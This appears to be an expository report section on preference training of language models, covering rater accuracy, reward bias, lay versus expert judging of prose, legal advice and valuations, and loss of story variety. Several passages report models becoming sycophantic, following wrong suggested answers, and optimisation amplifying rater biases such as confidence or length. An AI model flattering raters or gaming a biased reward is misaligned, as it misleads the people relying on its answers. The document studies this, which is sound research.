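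Strong selection depends on accuracy among the highest-scoring answers. Average accuracy may be a poor guide to this, because a rater who reliably rejects incoherent valuations might still be fooled by a few polished but wrong ones. *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows that the result of best-of-n selection depends only on the average true quality of answers at each level of the score ranking. In the bell-curve model, quality rises steadily with score. If quality instead falls among the highest-scoring answers, picking from more answers can eventually make the chosen answer worse.

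Under the same rules, a trait that is identical in all of the starting model's answers does not change, because it has zero covariance with any reward. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues show that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the starting model's answers that have it. This is 0.25 when half the answers have the trait, about 0.01 when 1% do, and zero when all or none do. If a model never mentions the controlling case in its memos on some question, even perfect raters have no memo to reward for mentioning it. Training on other prompts might still teach the model to find the case, but the formula leaves out this effect because it covers one prompt at a time.

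### How a bias among raters reaches the reward

Optimisation amplifies a bias already in the reward. Shapira and colleagues trace this bias to comparisons between an answer that has a trait and one that lacks it. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the average difference in reward between the two equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the answer with the trait.

Because the average is over log-odds, a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. In an invented example, raters prefer the confident memo to the cautious one 60% of the time in each of nine comparisons. In a tenth, the confident memo cites the wrong country's law, and raters prefer it only 2% of the time. The log-odds for the first nine add up to 3.65 and those for the tenth are −3.89, so the average reward slightly favours the cautious memos. Lay raters who miss subtle errors but catch glaring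 ones might therefore offset part of their shared liking for confidence.

This analysis assumes unlimited comparisons and, for training, perfect optimisation. Real reward models learn from limited data and can have biases of their own. Still, in experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the difference in reward predicted whether best-of-n selection raised or lowered sycophancy.

### Tests in real training runs

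Two papers from November 2026 tested the covariance rule on small language models. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived a version of the rule that holds exactly for each training step and matches the Price equation from evolutionary biology. They trained a model on four-option arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost all of them, including wrong ones. When they were right 25% of the time or less, it did not learn to follow them. The equation's estimates of the total change were within 0.033 of the measured values.

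The reward in this experiment had no rater error. The model still became sycophantic because following the suggestion correlated with being correct during training. Perfect rater accuracy on the training prompts therefore doesn't guarantee good habits on prompts where that correlation no longer holds.

Soubki and colleagues used the model's probabilities from before and after each step, so their test explains changes but does not forecast them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, made forecasts before training began. They edited a reward model to raise or lower the value of features such as headings, lists and closing summaries, then carried out 54 training runs from six starting models. Using covariances from the starting models' answers, they correctly forecast the direction of all 20 changes for which the six forecasts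 agreed. The covariances also explained 82% of the change in the main features after 200 steps. Both figures exclude two of the eight edited reward models, under a rule set in advance, because those two made answers run on to the length limit.

Wang and colleagues also forecast how each edit would affect the gap between the reward and the scores of stronger judges. Over the first 30 steps, the forecasts ranked the edits almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200 the order had reversed. Covariances at the start therefore predict the early effects of training well, but they can be misleading about the final result. The early changes also did not depend on $\beta$, because the penalty has little effect until the model has moved some distance from its starting point. Until then, the learning rate and the number of steps determine the pace of change.

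### When rewarding one task draws effort from another

So far, poor rater accuracy has mostly meant slower improvement, but work that is hard to judge can also get worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain how in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a classic economics paper about workers who divide their attention between several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills to concentrate on the basic skills tested.

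In their model, the burden of work depends only on total effort, so an hour spent on one task makes an hour on another more burdensome. They also assume people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. A homeowner who hires a builder can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the builder's attention to detail. Any bonus for finishing on time makes the builder put all effort into speed. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee.

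The limited resource in this argument may be the drift from the starting model that the penalty allows, since a language model doesn't get tired or prefer easy work. In the example of the biased raters, confidence moves twice as far as quality. Drift, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, grows with the square of each movement, so confidence accounts for 80% of it and quality for only 20%. If the reward depended on quality alone, the same total drift would improve quality 2.2 times as much.

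In this example, rewarding confidence slows the gain in quality but does not reverse it, because the two traits vary independently. Quality falls only if the rewarded traits conflict with it strongly enough, for instance if a shorter, more readable memo omits exceptions that the client needs to know. Applying little optimisation pressure to legal memos would be the equivalent of the builder's fixed fee, and would preserve whatever quality the model learned from good legal writing in pretraining.

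Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the conclusion changes when tasks support each other. If practising basic skills makes higher-level teaching easier, the employer should reward basic skills more strongly. Similarly, if clear writing helps a model reason about law, rewarding clarity could improve legal work that raters cannot judge. They also propose giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A developer could train separate models for casual writing and legal work, with different rewards, but each model would lose any benefit it might have gained from the other's training.

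### What the selection model leaves out

The formula gives gains in units of $s$, the spread of quality among the model's answers, which may differ between domains. If the model's valuations varied four times as much as its essays on some common scale of quality, an $r$ of 0.2 would improve the valuations by 1.41 units, compared with 1.24 for the essays. The valuations would then improve faster even though their raters were less accurate. But essays and valuations have no obvious common scale, so any claim that one improves faster than the other depends partly on the choice of units.

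Spread also shrinks as training succeeds. Suppose that after one round of selection the model reproduces the chosen answers exactly, and that rater accuracy stays the same. The essays' spread falls to about 0.81 of its original size, while the valuations' spread hardly changes. A second round would then add 1.00 to the essays and 0.35 to the valuations, so the essays' gain falls from 3.5 times the valuations' gain to 2.9 times.

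*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats reward growth during training as proportional to the remaining spread among answers to the same prompt. With one constant fitted on a single run, the rule's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. Growth stops when the model reliably gives answers as good as the best it could previously find in several attempts.

The quality of real work often has an upper limit, which a bell curve does not. A short email can only be so polite, and once nearly all of a model's emails have a suitable tone, training on even accurate ratings can improve them little. Valuations may have much more room for improvement. A mature model could therefore improve faster at valuation than at email, even if preference training worked exactly as the formula describes. The prediction is most plausible for models that start with similar room for improvement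 in both domains.

The comparison of essays with valuations assumed the same number of answers and one rater for each domain, but developers can choose to spend more on some domains. A developer who cares about finance can collect 25 ratings per valuation or hire specialists. If the raters' errors are independent, 25 lay ratings per valuation would remove the essays' advantage at 25 times the labelling cost. If the raters share a bias, hiring specialists who don't share that bias is a better use of the money.

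Finally, the formula treats each domain as having its own model, although one network writes both the essays and the valuations. It therefore relies on the fourth premise, that gains stay in the domain where raters rewarded them.

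## Prose style as judged by lay readers and by trained writers

The worked examples of best-of-n selection assumed that lay raters had an accuracy of 0.7 for essays and 0.2 for company valuations. But when researchers used short literary excerpts to test whether lay people judge prose well, general readers and trained writers preferred different texts.

### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

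For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. The writers imitated 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood, in excerpts of up to 450 words. Their instructions contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of the excerpt's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions. This produced 150 pairs, each matching a human excerpt with an AI excerpt on the same content.

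The 28 writers and 516 general readers then compared the excerpts without knowing who or what had written them. The writers never judged their own work. The general readers all had college degrees but no training in creative writing. Both groups chose which excerpt was better written and, with the original author's passage also in view, which came closer to its style. Including a later round with fine-tuned models, the readers made 10,920 comparisons.

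The trained readers strongly preferred the human writing on quality (odds ratio 0.13, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.28), while the general readers preferred the AI writing (odds ratio 1.82, 95% confidence interval 1.53 to 2.15). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no preference.

These ratios look more extreme than the choices behind them. The calculation divides the odds that readers pick the AI excerpt by the odds that they pick the human one. If readers pick the AI excerpt 57.4% of the time, its odds are 57.4/42.6, or 1.35. The human excerpt's odds are 42.6/57.4, or 0.74, and dividing 1.35 by 0.74 gives 1.82. Because one excerpt's win is the other's loss, the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds, and the share $p$ of choices that went to the AI is

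$$p = \frac{\sqrt{OR}}{1+\sqrt{OR}}$$

The odds ratio of 0.13 corresponds to trained readers choosing the AI excerpt about 27% of the time. General readers chose it somewhat more than half the time.

The groups also differed in how often their members agreed. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured this with kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

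Trained readers agreed with each other about quality more than general readers did (kappa 0.41 versus 0.08). Assuming chance agreement of 50%, these values mean that two trained readers agreed about 70% of the time and two general readers about 54%. General readers as a group tended to prefer the AI's writing, but one reader's choice barely helped predict another's.

### What each group rewarded

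A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), explains some of the difference by analysing the reasons that the 28 trained readers and 131 lay judges wrote for their choices. Lay judges mostly praised writing that flowed well, was organised and was easy to follow. They often called a passage moving or beautiful without saying why. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and more often quoted particular lines. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' inner lives and what an image added to the passage, and they marked down excerpts that explained too much.

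In one pair of excerpts, a trained reader admired the second for its idiosyncratic voice and internet slang, while a lay judge preferred the first because they had to reread the second. Another lay judge complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences. An imitation of a difficult author could therefore lose a quality comparison because it was faithful.

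Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for such differences across five earlier datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, lexical diversity and how much the emotional tone varied. They then trained a small statistical model for each reader to predict which of two stories that reader would rate higher, and recorded which features each model relied on.

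The clustering used no information about the readers' backgrounds, but it produced one cluster of mostly lay readers and another of mostly critics and professional writers. Literature students appeared in both. The mostly lay cluster gave more weight to readability, sentence structure and vocabulary, and the other to the development of themes, rhetorical variety and changes in feeling. Marco and colleagues conclude that a single standard of good writing may be an oversimplification.

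Their data also show how much the choice of comparison can affect the result. Readers preferred the AI text 57.6% of the time in a dataset of film synopses that business students judged, but only 2.2% of the time in one where experts compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. The AI models and human writers also differed between datasets, so this gap does not measure the effect of expertise. For the same reason, the two clusters might partly reflect which texts people judged. The study of imitated authors avoids this problem because both groups judged the same pairs.

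### The reversal after fine-tuning

Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to write the excerpts from their descriptions. The models learned by imitation, without anyone rating their answers. The median cost, including generating the text, was $81 per author.

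Both groups now preferred the AI excerpts. The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI excerpt, converted from odds ratios where necessary.

| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Quality | 27% | 58% |
| Trained | Closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General | Quality | 57% | 70% |
| General | Closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

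Fine-tuning also removed many signs of machine writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers liked prompted excerpts less when Pangram rated them as more machine-like, whereas general readers did not penalise them. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of this effect among trained readers, so clichés were only a small part of what they disliked, unless counting clichés understates their role.

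The reversal shows that a model could learn to write prose that trained readers liked by learning from the authors' books instead of from anyone's ratings. GPT-4o had already gone through preference training, so any harm this had done to its style could be reversed at little cost.

The study cannot show that preference training caused the earlier style, because it did not vary that training or include a base model for comparison. The clichés could equally have come from web text or from the examples used in the imitation stage.

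General readers also liked the fine-tuned excerpts more than the prompted ones, judging by how often each beat the human writing. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, general readers would choose a fine-tuned excerpt over a prompted one about 63% of the time, and trained readers about 79%. These estimates are rough because the study did not compare the two kinds of AI excerpt directly and the rounds used different sets of authors and models. They suggest that lay raters could have rewarded the better style, though less reliably than trained readers, if the model had produced it for them to compare.

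### Sameness that a pair of answers cannot show

A rater comparing two stories cannot tell whether the model writes much the same story every time, so they have no reason to penalize repetition that a regular reader could fairly object to. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four recent models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, using simple requests such as "Write a story". Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of the same 11 words, 51.2% contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias.

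One explanation is that raters favour familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had marked as equally correct, and used a base model's probabilities to measure how typical each answer was. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. This evidence is limited because equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, and the more typical ones may have been clearer.

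Zhang and colleagues then worked out what such a bias would do in training. They write the reward as true quality plus $\alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the standard objective gives the best attainable model:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\gamma}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

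Among answers of equal quality, only the first factor matters. Suppose the starting model is three times as likely to set a story in a lighthouse as in a laundrette, and both stories are equally good. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and $\beta$ at 0.25, $\gamma$ is 3 and the odds rise from 3:1 to 27:1. A slight preference for the familiar can thus make a model's answers much more alike, especially in creative work, where many answers are about equally good.

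Several teams have measured variety after each stage of training to find out which stages reduce it. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four versions of the open model OLMo 32B continue stories from *The New Yorker* and two amateur collections. For the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's style varied from story to story about six times as much as the human writers' style did. Variation fell to 0.84 times the human level after imitation training and 0.49 times after preference training, then barely changed after verifiable-reward training. A change in how the researchers prompted the model explains part of the first drop but none of the second.

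Li and colleagues considered whether training had only cut melodrama and erratic turns, as an editor would. They rejected this partly because the final model was further from human writing in its emotions than the base model had been. But their figures for conflict show the final model closer to human writing. Conflict appeared in about 47% of the base model's sentences, 20% of the human writers' and 7.5% of the final model's, so training roughly halved the gap, though it left the model with less conflict than the human writers instead of more. Their better argument is that the model's style moved further during training from the *New Yorker* stories, which professional editors had helped produce. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the flatter stories were worse.

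Imitation training can reduce variety more than preference training does. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured this in two versions of Olmo 3 7B across 15 tasks. One version lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning during imitation training and 4% during preference training. The other, which used broader imitation data, lost 38% during imitation training and 23% during preference training. By contrast, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which imitation training preserved variety and preference training reduced it.

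Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, also found an early loss. They measured how easily an unrelated base model could predict stories from two families of small models. Nearly all the increase in predictability came with imitation training. They then tested whether the trained models, used as judges, had also come to favor predictable stories, because training on such judges' ratings could make stories still more predictable. Any such shift was small, at most about five percentage points. But one trained judge, asked which text was "more creative", chose a version of a story with its words in random order over the original 87% of the time.

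Preference training can also increase variety if the preferred answers are varied. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), it reduced the average similarity between small models' teaching texts by 16%. The preferred answers were easy to identify in that study because human and model writing differed. However, only 76% of the mathematics problems that one model wrote after the training were solvable, so more variety did not guarantee good work.

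None of these results shows how lay raters' taste affects a model. Olmo's developers, for instance, had a GPT model judge some of the preference pairs. Hamilton and Mimno found their 11 words in 3.0% of the stories in Olmo 3's imitation data, 8.0% in its preference data and 10.9% in its reinforcement-learning data. Even the highest figure is far below 88.3%, so training must have amplified the pattern. They don't establish the cause, but suggest models may learn to avoid the copyrighted characters and adult content common in the other stories.

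Prompting can recover at least some of the lost variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers with a probability for each, instead of a single answer, the variety of their creative writing rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The sameness is therefore partly a default behavior rather than a limit on what models can write.

Raters who compare stories one pair at a time are likely to miss a loss of variety. In the Olmo 3 study, the trained versions' stories had 63% less variety than the base model's, yet an AI judge preferred them in more than 97% of comparisons. The individual stories could have improved even though the collection became monotonous.

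### Poor judges or different tastes

If trained readers define good prose, lay readers judge literary prose badly. In the companion paper, which settled each pair by majority vote, trained readers chose the human excerpt in 82.7% of pairs and lay readers in 44.0%. Because these rates differ by 38.7 percentage points, the two majorities agreed on at most 61.3% of pairs. That upper limit corresponds to a rater accuracy of about 0.35 under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, half the 0.7 assumed for essays.

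This estimate comes from comparisons between human and AI writing, whereas preference training usually compares two AI answers. Lay readers may judge more accurately when one answer is incoherent, as often happened with early models, and less accurately when both are polished and differ only in craft. Their accuracy in judging prose could therefore fall as models improve.

There are reasons not to treat the trained readers as the final authority. They came from similar programmes, so their agreement may partly reflect shared schooling. They may also have recognised the style of AI writing and marked it down for that reason, though the excerpts were unlabelled. When Chakrabarty and Dhillon later told 21 of them which of their preferred excerpts were AI-written, several began to question their criteria. One said they had been looking "primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the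 easier excerpt over the more original one, much as the lay judges did.

Alternatively, general readers may know what they enjoy and want something different from prose, in which case their low agreement reflects varied tastes rather than carelessness. The evidence partly supports both views. Both groups responded well to fine-tuning, so their standards overlap, but general readers seem to put more weight on ease of reading. They may also have read less closely, which is not a matter of taste.

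If the first view is right, lay raters share a bias toward smooth, easily followed prose. On the prompted excerpts, the general readers' choices correspond to a reward about 0.30 higher for the AI excerpt, and the trained readers' choices to a reward about 1.02 lower. With $\beta$ at 0.25 and two equally likely styles, training on the general readers' reward would favour the AI's style by about 3 to 1, while training on the trained readers' reward would favour the human style by about 59 to 1. Lay approval of literary prose could then rise while its craft declined, as the third premise predicts for law and finance. Literary prose would no longer be a clear example of work that preference training reliably improves.

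Under the second view, lay approval is the right measure of prose, and preference training improves prose by raising that approval. But a single style can raise approval only so far. With kappa at 0.08, even a model that always supplied the more popular of two excerpts would please a given general reader at most about 64% of the time. Better-qualified raters would not raise this limit, but a model that adapted to each reader could.

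The dispute between lay readers and trained writers does not arise for much everyday writing, which mainly needs to be easy to follow. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), people wrote a paragraph giving their opinion and edited an AI version of it. They preferred the AI version in 63.0% of 4,503 cases, and about half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better than their own paragraph. This suggests that preference for AI prose extends beyond literary imitation, although participants knew which version was the AI's and had improved it with their edits.

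A *New York Times* quiz in March 2026 found a similar but weaker result for general readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages. The statistics site FlowingData (2026) points out that short, isolated passages do not require sustained coherence and that longer ones would probably favour human writers. The 450-word excerpts have the same limitation, and their prompted versions came from models that developers have since replaced several times.

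The prediction about prose and law is therefore most likely to hold for emails, summaries and plain explanations, where text that a lay reader struggles to follow is faulty. In a novel, a trained reader may value that difficulty.

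## Who can recognise correct work in law and valuation

In the UK, many people already rely on their own judgement of AI legal advice. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI for advice* (2026) reports a survey of 3,287 people by a British legal charity and its research partner. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the past two years, 233 had discussed it with a chatbot. Anyone who does this has to decide whether the answer is good enough to act on, and lay raters in preference training make a similar decision when they compare two answers to a legal question.

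### Lay readers of legal advice

*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of whether lay people would act on legal advice. A specialist lawyer and GPT-4o each wrote roughly a paragraph of advice on each of 18 short problems in British traffic, planning and property law. Lay participants then rated, from 1 to 9, how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

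The 50 participants who did not know who had written the advice gave GPT-4o an average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. A second group of 78 gave averages of 7.08 and 6.82. Another 50 knew the source of each answer, and their averages of 7.42 and 7.30 did not differ significantly. The preference for GPT-4o was small, and participants were fairly willing to act on almost any of the advice. GPT-4o's answers were shorter than the lawyers' (an average of 124 words against 170) and scored as harder to read, so people did not prefer them for being longer or easier to read.

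Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct, so their figures measure approval. In one of their examples, a homeowner wanted to put up a coloured metal fence, but the council had insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o cited several sections of planning law and advised complying with the council. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits doesn't normally need planning permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the house is listed or in a protected area. A reader who followed GPT-4o's advice might give up a fence they were entitled to build, and a lay reader could not easily tell which answer stated the law correctly.

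A preference for AI advice isn't necessarily a mistake, however. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), four AI products and a group of lawyers answered 200 American legal research questions. The AI products averaged 80% on accuracy and the lawyers 71%, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025). Lay readers who preferred the AI answers in a test like this might often be choosing the more accurate answers, even if they couldn't say why.

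Experts have shown a similar preference. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) asked 16 American contracts professors to answer questions of the kind students bring to office hours. The professors then compared their colleagues' answers with those of two Google AI systems, without knowing which was which, and preferred the AI answer about 75% of the time. They flagged 3.5% of AI answers as likely to mislead students or hinder their learning, compared with 12.1% of professors' answers. Longer answers tended to win, but length and the other stylistic features the team measured explained only part of the AI's advantage.

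The professors chose the answer they would rather give a student and did not grade correctness, so their choices also measure approval, though it is better informed. Lay readers and experts both tended to prefer the AI's answers on law, whereas general readers and trained writers disagreed about literary excerpts. The agreement on law is only weak evidence that lay people judge legal work well, because the two studies used different questions, models and legal systems. Lay readers may also have preferred the AI for worse reasons than the professors did.

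The second premise rests on indirect evidence in law, because none of these studies measured lay rater accuracy directly. That would require both groups to judge the same pairs of answers after lawyers had established which was correct. Some of the indirect evidence comes from *LexPilot* (2026), in which sixteen undergraduates, half of them law students, read about a real case for two minutes and then wrote a request for legal advice from memory. The law students included 86.6% of the facts that experts considered key to the dispute, and the others included 68.1%, although their requests were of similar length. Somebody who doesn't know that a fact matters probably won't notice when an answer ignores it.

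*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) similarly argues that people who go to court without a lawyer write the prompts most likely to draw errors from a model and are the least able to detect those errors. Some do look for help. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) found Reddit users who compared several models' answers or asked a forum to review them. Others acted on advice because it looked like a lawyer's work and reassured them.

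### How closely lawyers agree on a grade

*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, describes a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. If the professors' errors were independent and their consensus was right, one professor's grades would have a correlation with the essays' true quality of 0.76, the square root of 0.58, and that professor would pick the better of two essays about 78% of the time.

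German graders have differed widely too. In one mock exam, 15 or 16 people marked each script using a model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. A scheme can narrow such gaps. Strecker and colleagues compared two groups of graders in a different mock exam, and Nagl gives the spread as 5.25 points without a scheme and 2.94 with one.

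Some of this disagreement may not be error. German examination law forbids graders to mark a solution wrong if it is defensible and well argued, even when it departs from the model answer. Two lawyers can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both write a good memo. Clear rules reduce such disagreement. Three examiners grading Thai bar-exam answers had an agreement score of only 0.36 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement, but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit.

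Cues unrelated to the law can also influence people with legal training. In *It Cannot Be Right If It Was Written by AI* (2024), law students gave documents an average correctness rating of 4.81 when they were labelled as human-written and 4.19 when they were labelled as AI-written. Raters in preference training usually know that both answers come from a model, so this bias should matter less there.

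### Lawyers comparing work from one model

Exam essays come from many students and vary a great deal. Preference training usually requires a harder judgement, choosing the better of two answers from the same model. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as summarising a credit agreement or outlining objections to a subpoena.

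Claude Opus 4.6 did each task at three levels, with instructions asking for excellent, good or intermediate work on six qualities, including precision, completeness and willingness to take a position. For each task, a lawyer either scored one output from each level against an expert rubric or compared the three outputs in pairs. The team then checked which method ranked the outputs closer to the intended order.

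| Measure | Pairwise choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling all judgements on a task | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of individual comparisons that matched the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per evaluation | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A single lawyer's choice was only moderately informative, as the second row shows. Pairwise choices look almost perfect in the first row because it pools them. Each task had about 17 choices for each pair of levels. If each lawyer independently has a 66.9% chance of matching the intended order, a majority of 17 will match it about 93% of the time. The pooled choices matched it in 91% of cases.

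Two lawyers comparing the same two levels favoured the same one 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected if their errors were independent (0.669² + 0.331²). Two general readers agreed about as often on the quality of literary excerpts. However, the lawyers usually saw different versions of the outputs, which would have reduced their agreement.

Under the bell-curve assumptions from the best-of-n examples, 66.9% corresponds to a rater accuracy of roughly 0.51, compared with 0.76 for the professors grading essays. Experts may well find one model's outputs harder to tell apart than students' essays. The team also made the task hard on purpose, because other ways of varying quality had produced differences that a model judge identified up to 90% of the time, and they didn't want the comparisons to be trivial. The lawyers would presumably have been more accurate if one memo had missed the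 controlling case.

Developers can afford to average out random error among experts by pooling their choices. Seventeen choices for one comparison take about 33 minutes in total at the median time. Yang and colleagues valued most of their lawyers' time at $125 an hour, so one pooled comparison would cost about $68. Collecting one for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 comparison prompts would cost about $2.2 million.

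### An order that the researchers constructed

Yang and colleagues had no neutral standard for comparing the two methods in *JudgmentBench*, so they created the intended order through their instructions to the model. That order is therefore not an independent measure of quality. They considered court outcomes but rejected them because bad facts or clearly favourable law can decide a case regardless of the quality of the brief.

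Their instructions also changed the length of the work. Picking the longer output would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of pairs, far more often than the lawyers did. To see how much length mattered, the team had 12 lawyers rejudge 300 comparisons after the model had rewritten the weaker output to be longer than the excellent one. The lawyers chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% originally.

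If being longer helps the excellent output as much as being shorter hurts it, the lawyers would choose it 57.0% of the time at equal lengths. This corresponds to a rater accuracy of about 0.22, close to the figure assumed earlier for lay raters of company valuations. The 57.0% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 50.7% to 63.2%. It may also be too low, because a longer memo can cover more exceptions, and rewriting may have changed the content in other ways. But if lawyers do share a preference for length, pooling their choices would have strengthened its influence and contributed to the correlation of 0.908.

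Lawyers with four to seven years in practice matched the intended order 74.3% of the time, while those with 20 years or more matched it 55.7% of the time. This is another reason to doubt that the order reflects quality as the profession sees it, because one would expect senior lawyers to recognise that quality at least as well. They may have worked less carefully, or they may value something that the instructions did not vary, such as getting to the point. The gap could also be partly chance, since the most senior group had only seven lawyers.

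Claude Opus 4.8, used as a judge, matched the order in 89.0% of pairwise comparisons. It may judge legal work better than the lawyers do, or it may be better at detecting the length and style that each instruction produces. The design cannot separate these explanations.

The poor result for rubrics has similar limits. Two outputs received the same score on a given criterion in about three-quarters of comparisons. All the outputs came from one model with the same documents, so they probably covered many of the same points and differed more in depth. Nagl objects that real legal answers differ in which issues they address, which a rubric can capture. The narrower spread among German graders with a points scheme supports this objection. The *JudgmentBench* results therefore favour pairwise choices for ranking similar outputs, but they don't show that lawyers should stop using rubrics to check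 whether a memo covers the right issues.

A good rubric also doesn't guarantee that an LLM judge will notice a decisive error. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o used the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis to mark three model-written judgments from the qualifying exam for Poland's procurement appeals board. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100, according to Nagl. The human examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37. GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models may do better.

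### A valuation taken apart

Researchers have studied expert grading of legal answers far more than expert grading of valuations built by models. The structure of a valuation nevertheless shows where a rater could go wrong. Suppose a company will produce a cash flow of $C$ next year, which then grows at a rate $g$ forever. If investors require a return of $r$, known as the discount rate, the company is worth

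$$V = \frac{C}{r-g}$$

With a cash flow of 10.3 million, growth of 3% and a discount rate of 9%, the value is 10.3/0.06, or about 172 million. At a discount rate of 8%, it is 206 million, 20% more.

A program can check the division and confirm that each spreadsheet cell uses the right inputs. Given the intended formula, it can detect that a modeller used this year's cash flow of 10.0 million instead of next year's. That mistake would lower the value by about 3%, to 167 million.

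The choice between 8% and 9% matters much more, and neither rate contains an arithmetic error. An expert has to consider how risky the business is, how much it has borrowed and what investors could earn elsewhere. The expert should also ask whether the 3% growth includes inflation, as the discount rate usually does, and whether the company could keep growing at that pace. Small disagreements add up. Using the same cash flow and making no arithmetic errors, a cautious valuer who chose a discount rate of 10% and growth of 2% would arrive at 129 million, while an optimistic one would arrive at twice that, 258 million, by choosing 8% and 4%.

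Later events can only partly show whether the valuation was correct. Next year's accounts will show whether the forecast of 10.3 million was right, but under the original assumptions, about 57% of the value comes from cash flows more than ten years away. The right discount rate may never become clear, because it depends on the risks investors faced on the valuation date, and the company's later history shows only one of the possible outcomes. Even a sale a few years later would give a price under different market conditions.

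Professional valuers using the same method have disagreed by as much as the cautious and optimistic valuers in this example. After Dell's founder took the company private in 2013 for $13.75 a share, some shareholders asked a Delaware court to determine its fair value. The company and the shareholders each hired a leading specialist, and both specialists discounted forecast cash flows. The company's expert arrived at $12.68 a share and the shareholders' expert at $28.61. The court settled on $17.62 in 2016, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that decision the following year. The gap between the experts probably overstates how far neutral valuers would differ, because each was hired by one side.

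A lay rater comparing valuations of 172 million and 206 million might see no mistakes in either spreadsheet and have little to judge them by except the accompanying explanations. A specialist could do better by questioning the assumptions, but might not be able to show that either value was wrong. Expert ratings would teach a model to choose assumptions that specialists find reasonable, which is useful even if nobody can confirm the resulting value.

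### How far law and valuation are one category

Legal work divides in the same way between programs, experts and later events.

| What can settle the point | Legal memo | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|
| A program, immediately | Whether a cited case exists and the quotation is exact | Arithmetic and links between cells |
| An expert, after study | Whether the case supports the argument and which exceptions apply | Growth, risk and the choice of similar companies |
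| Later events | A court's ruling, if the dispute gets that far | Actual cash flows or a sale price |

Checking legal work takes experts a lot of effort. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, legal experts scored every response by hand for correctness and for whether its sources supported it. The team rejected cheaper self-checking by the tools and described the hand scoring as expensive and time-consuming.

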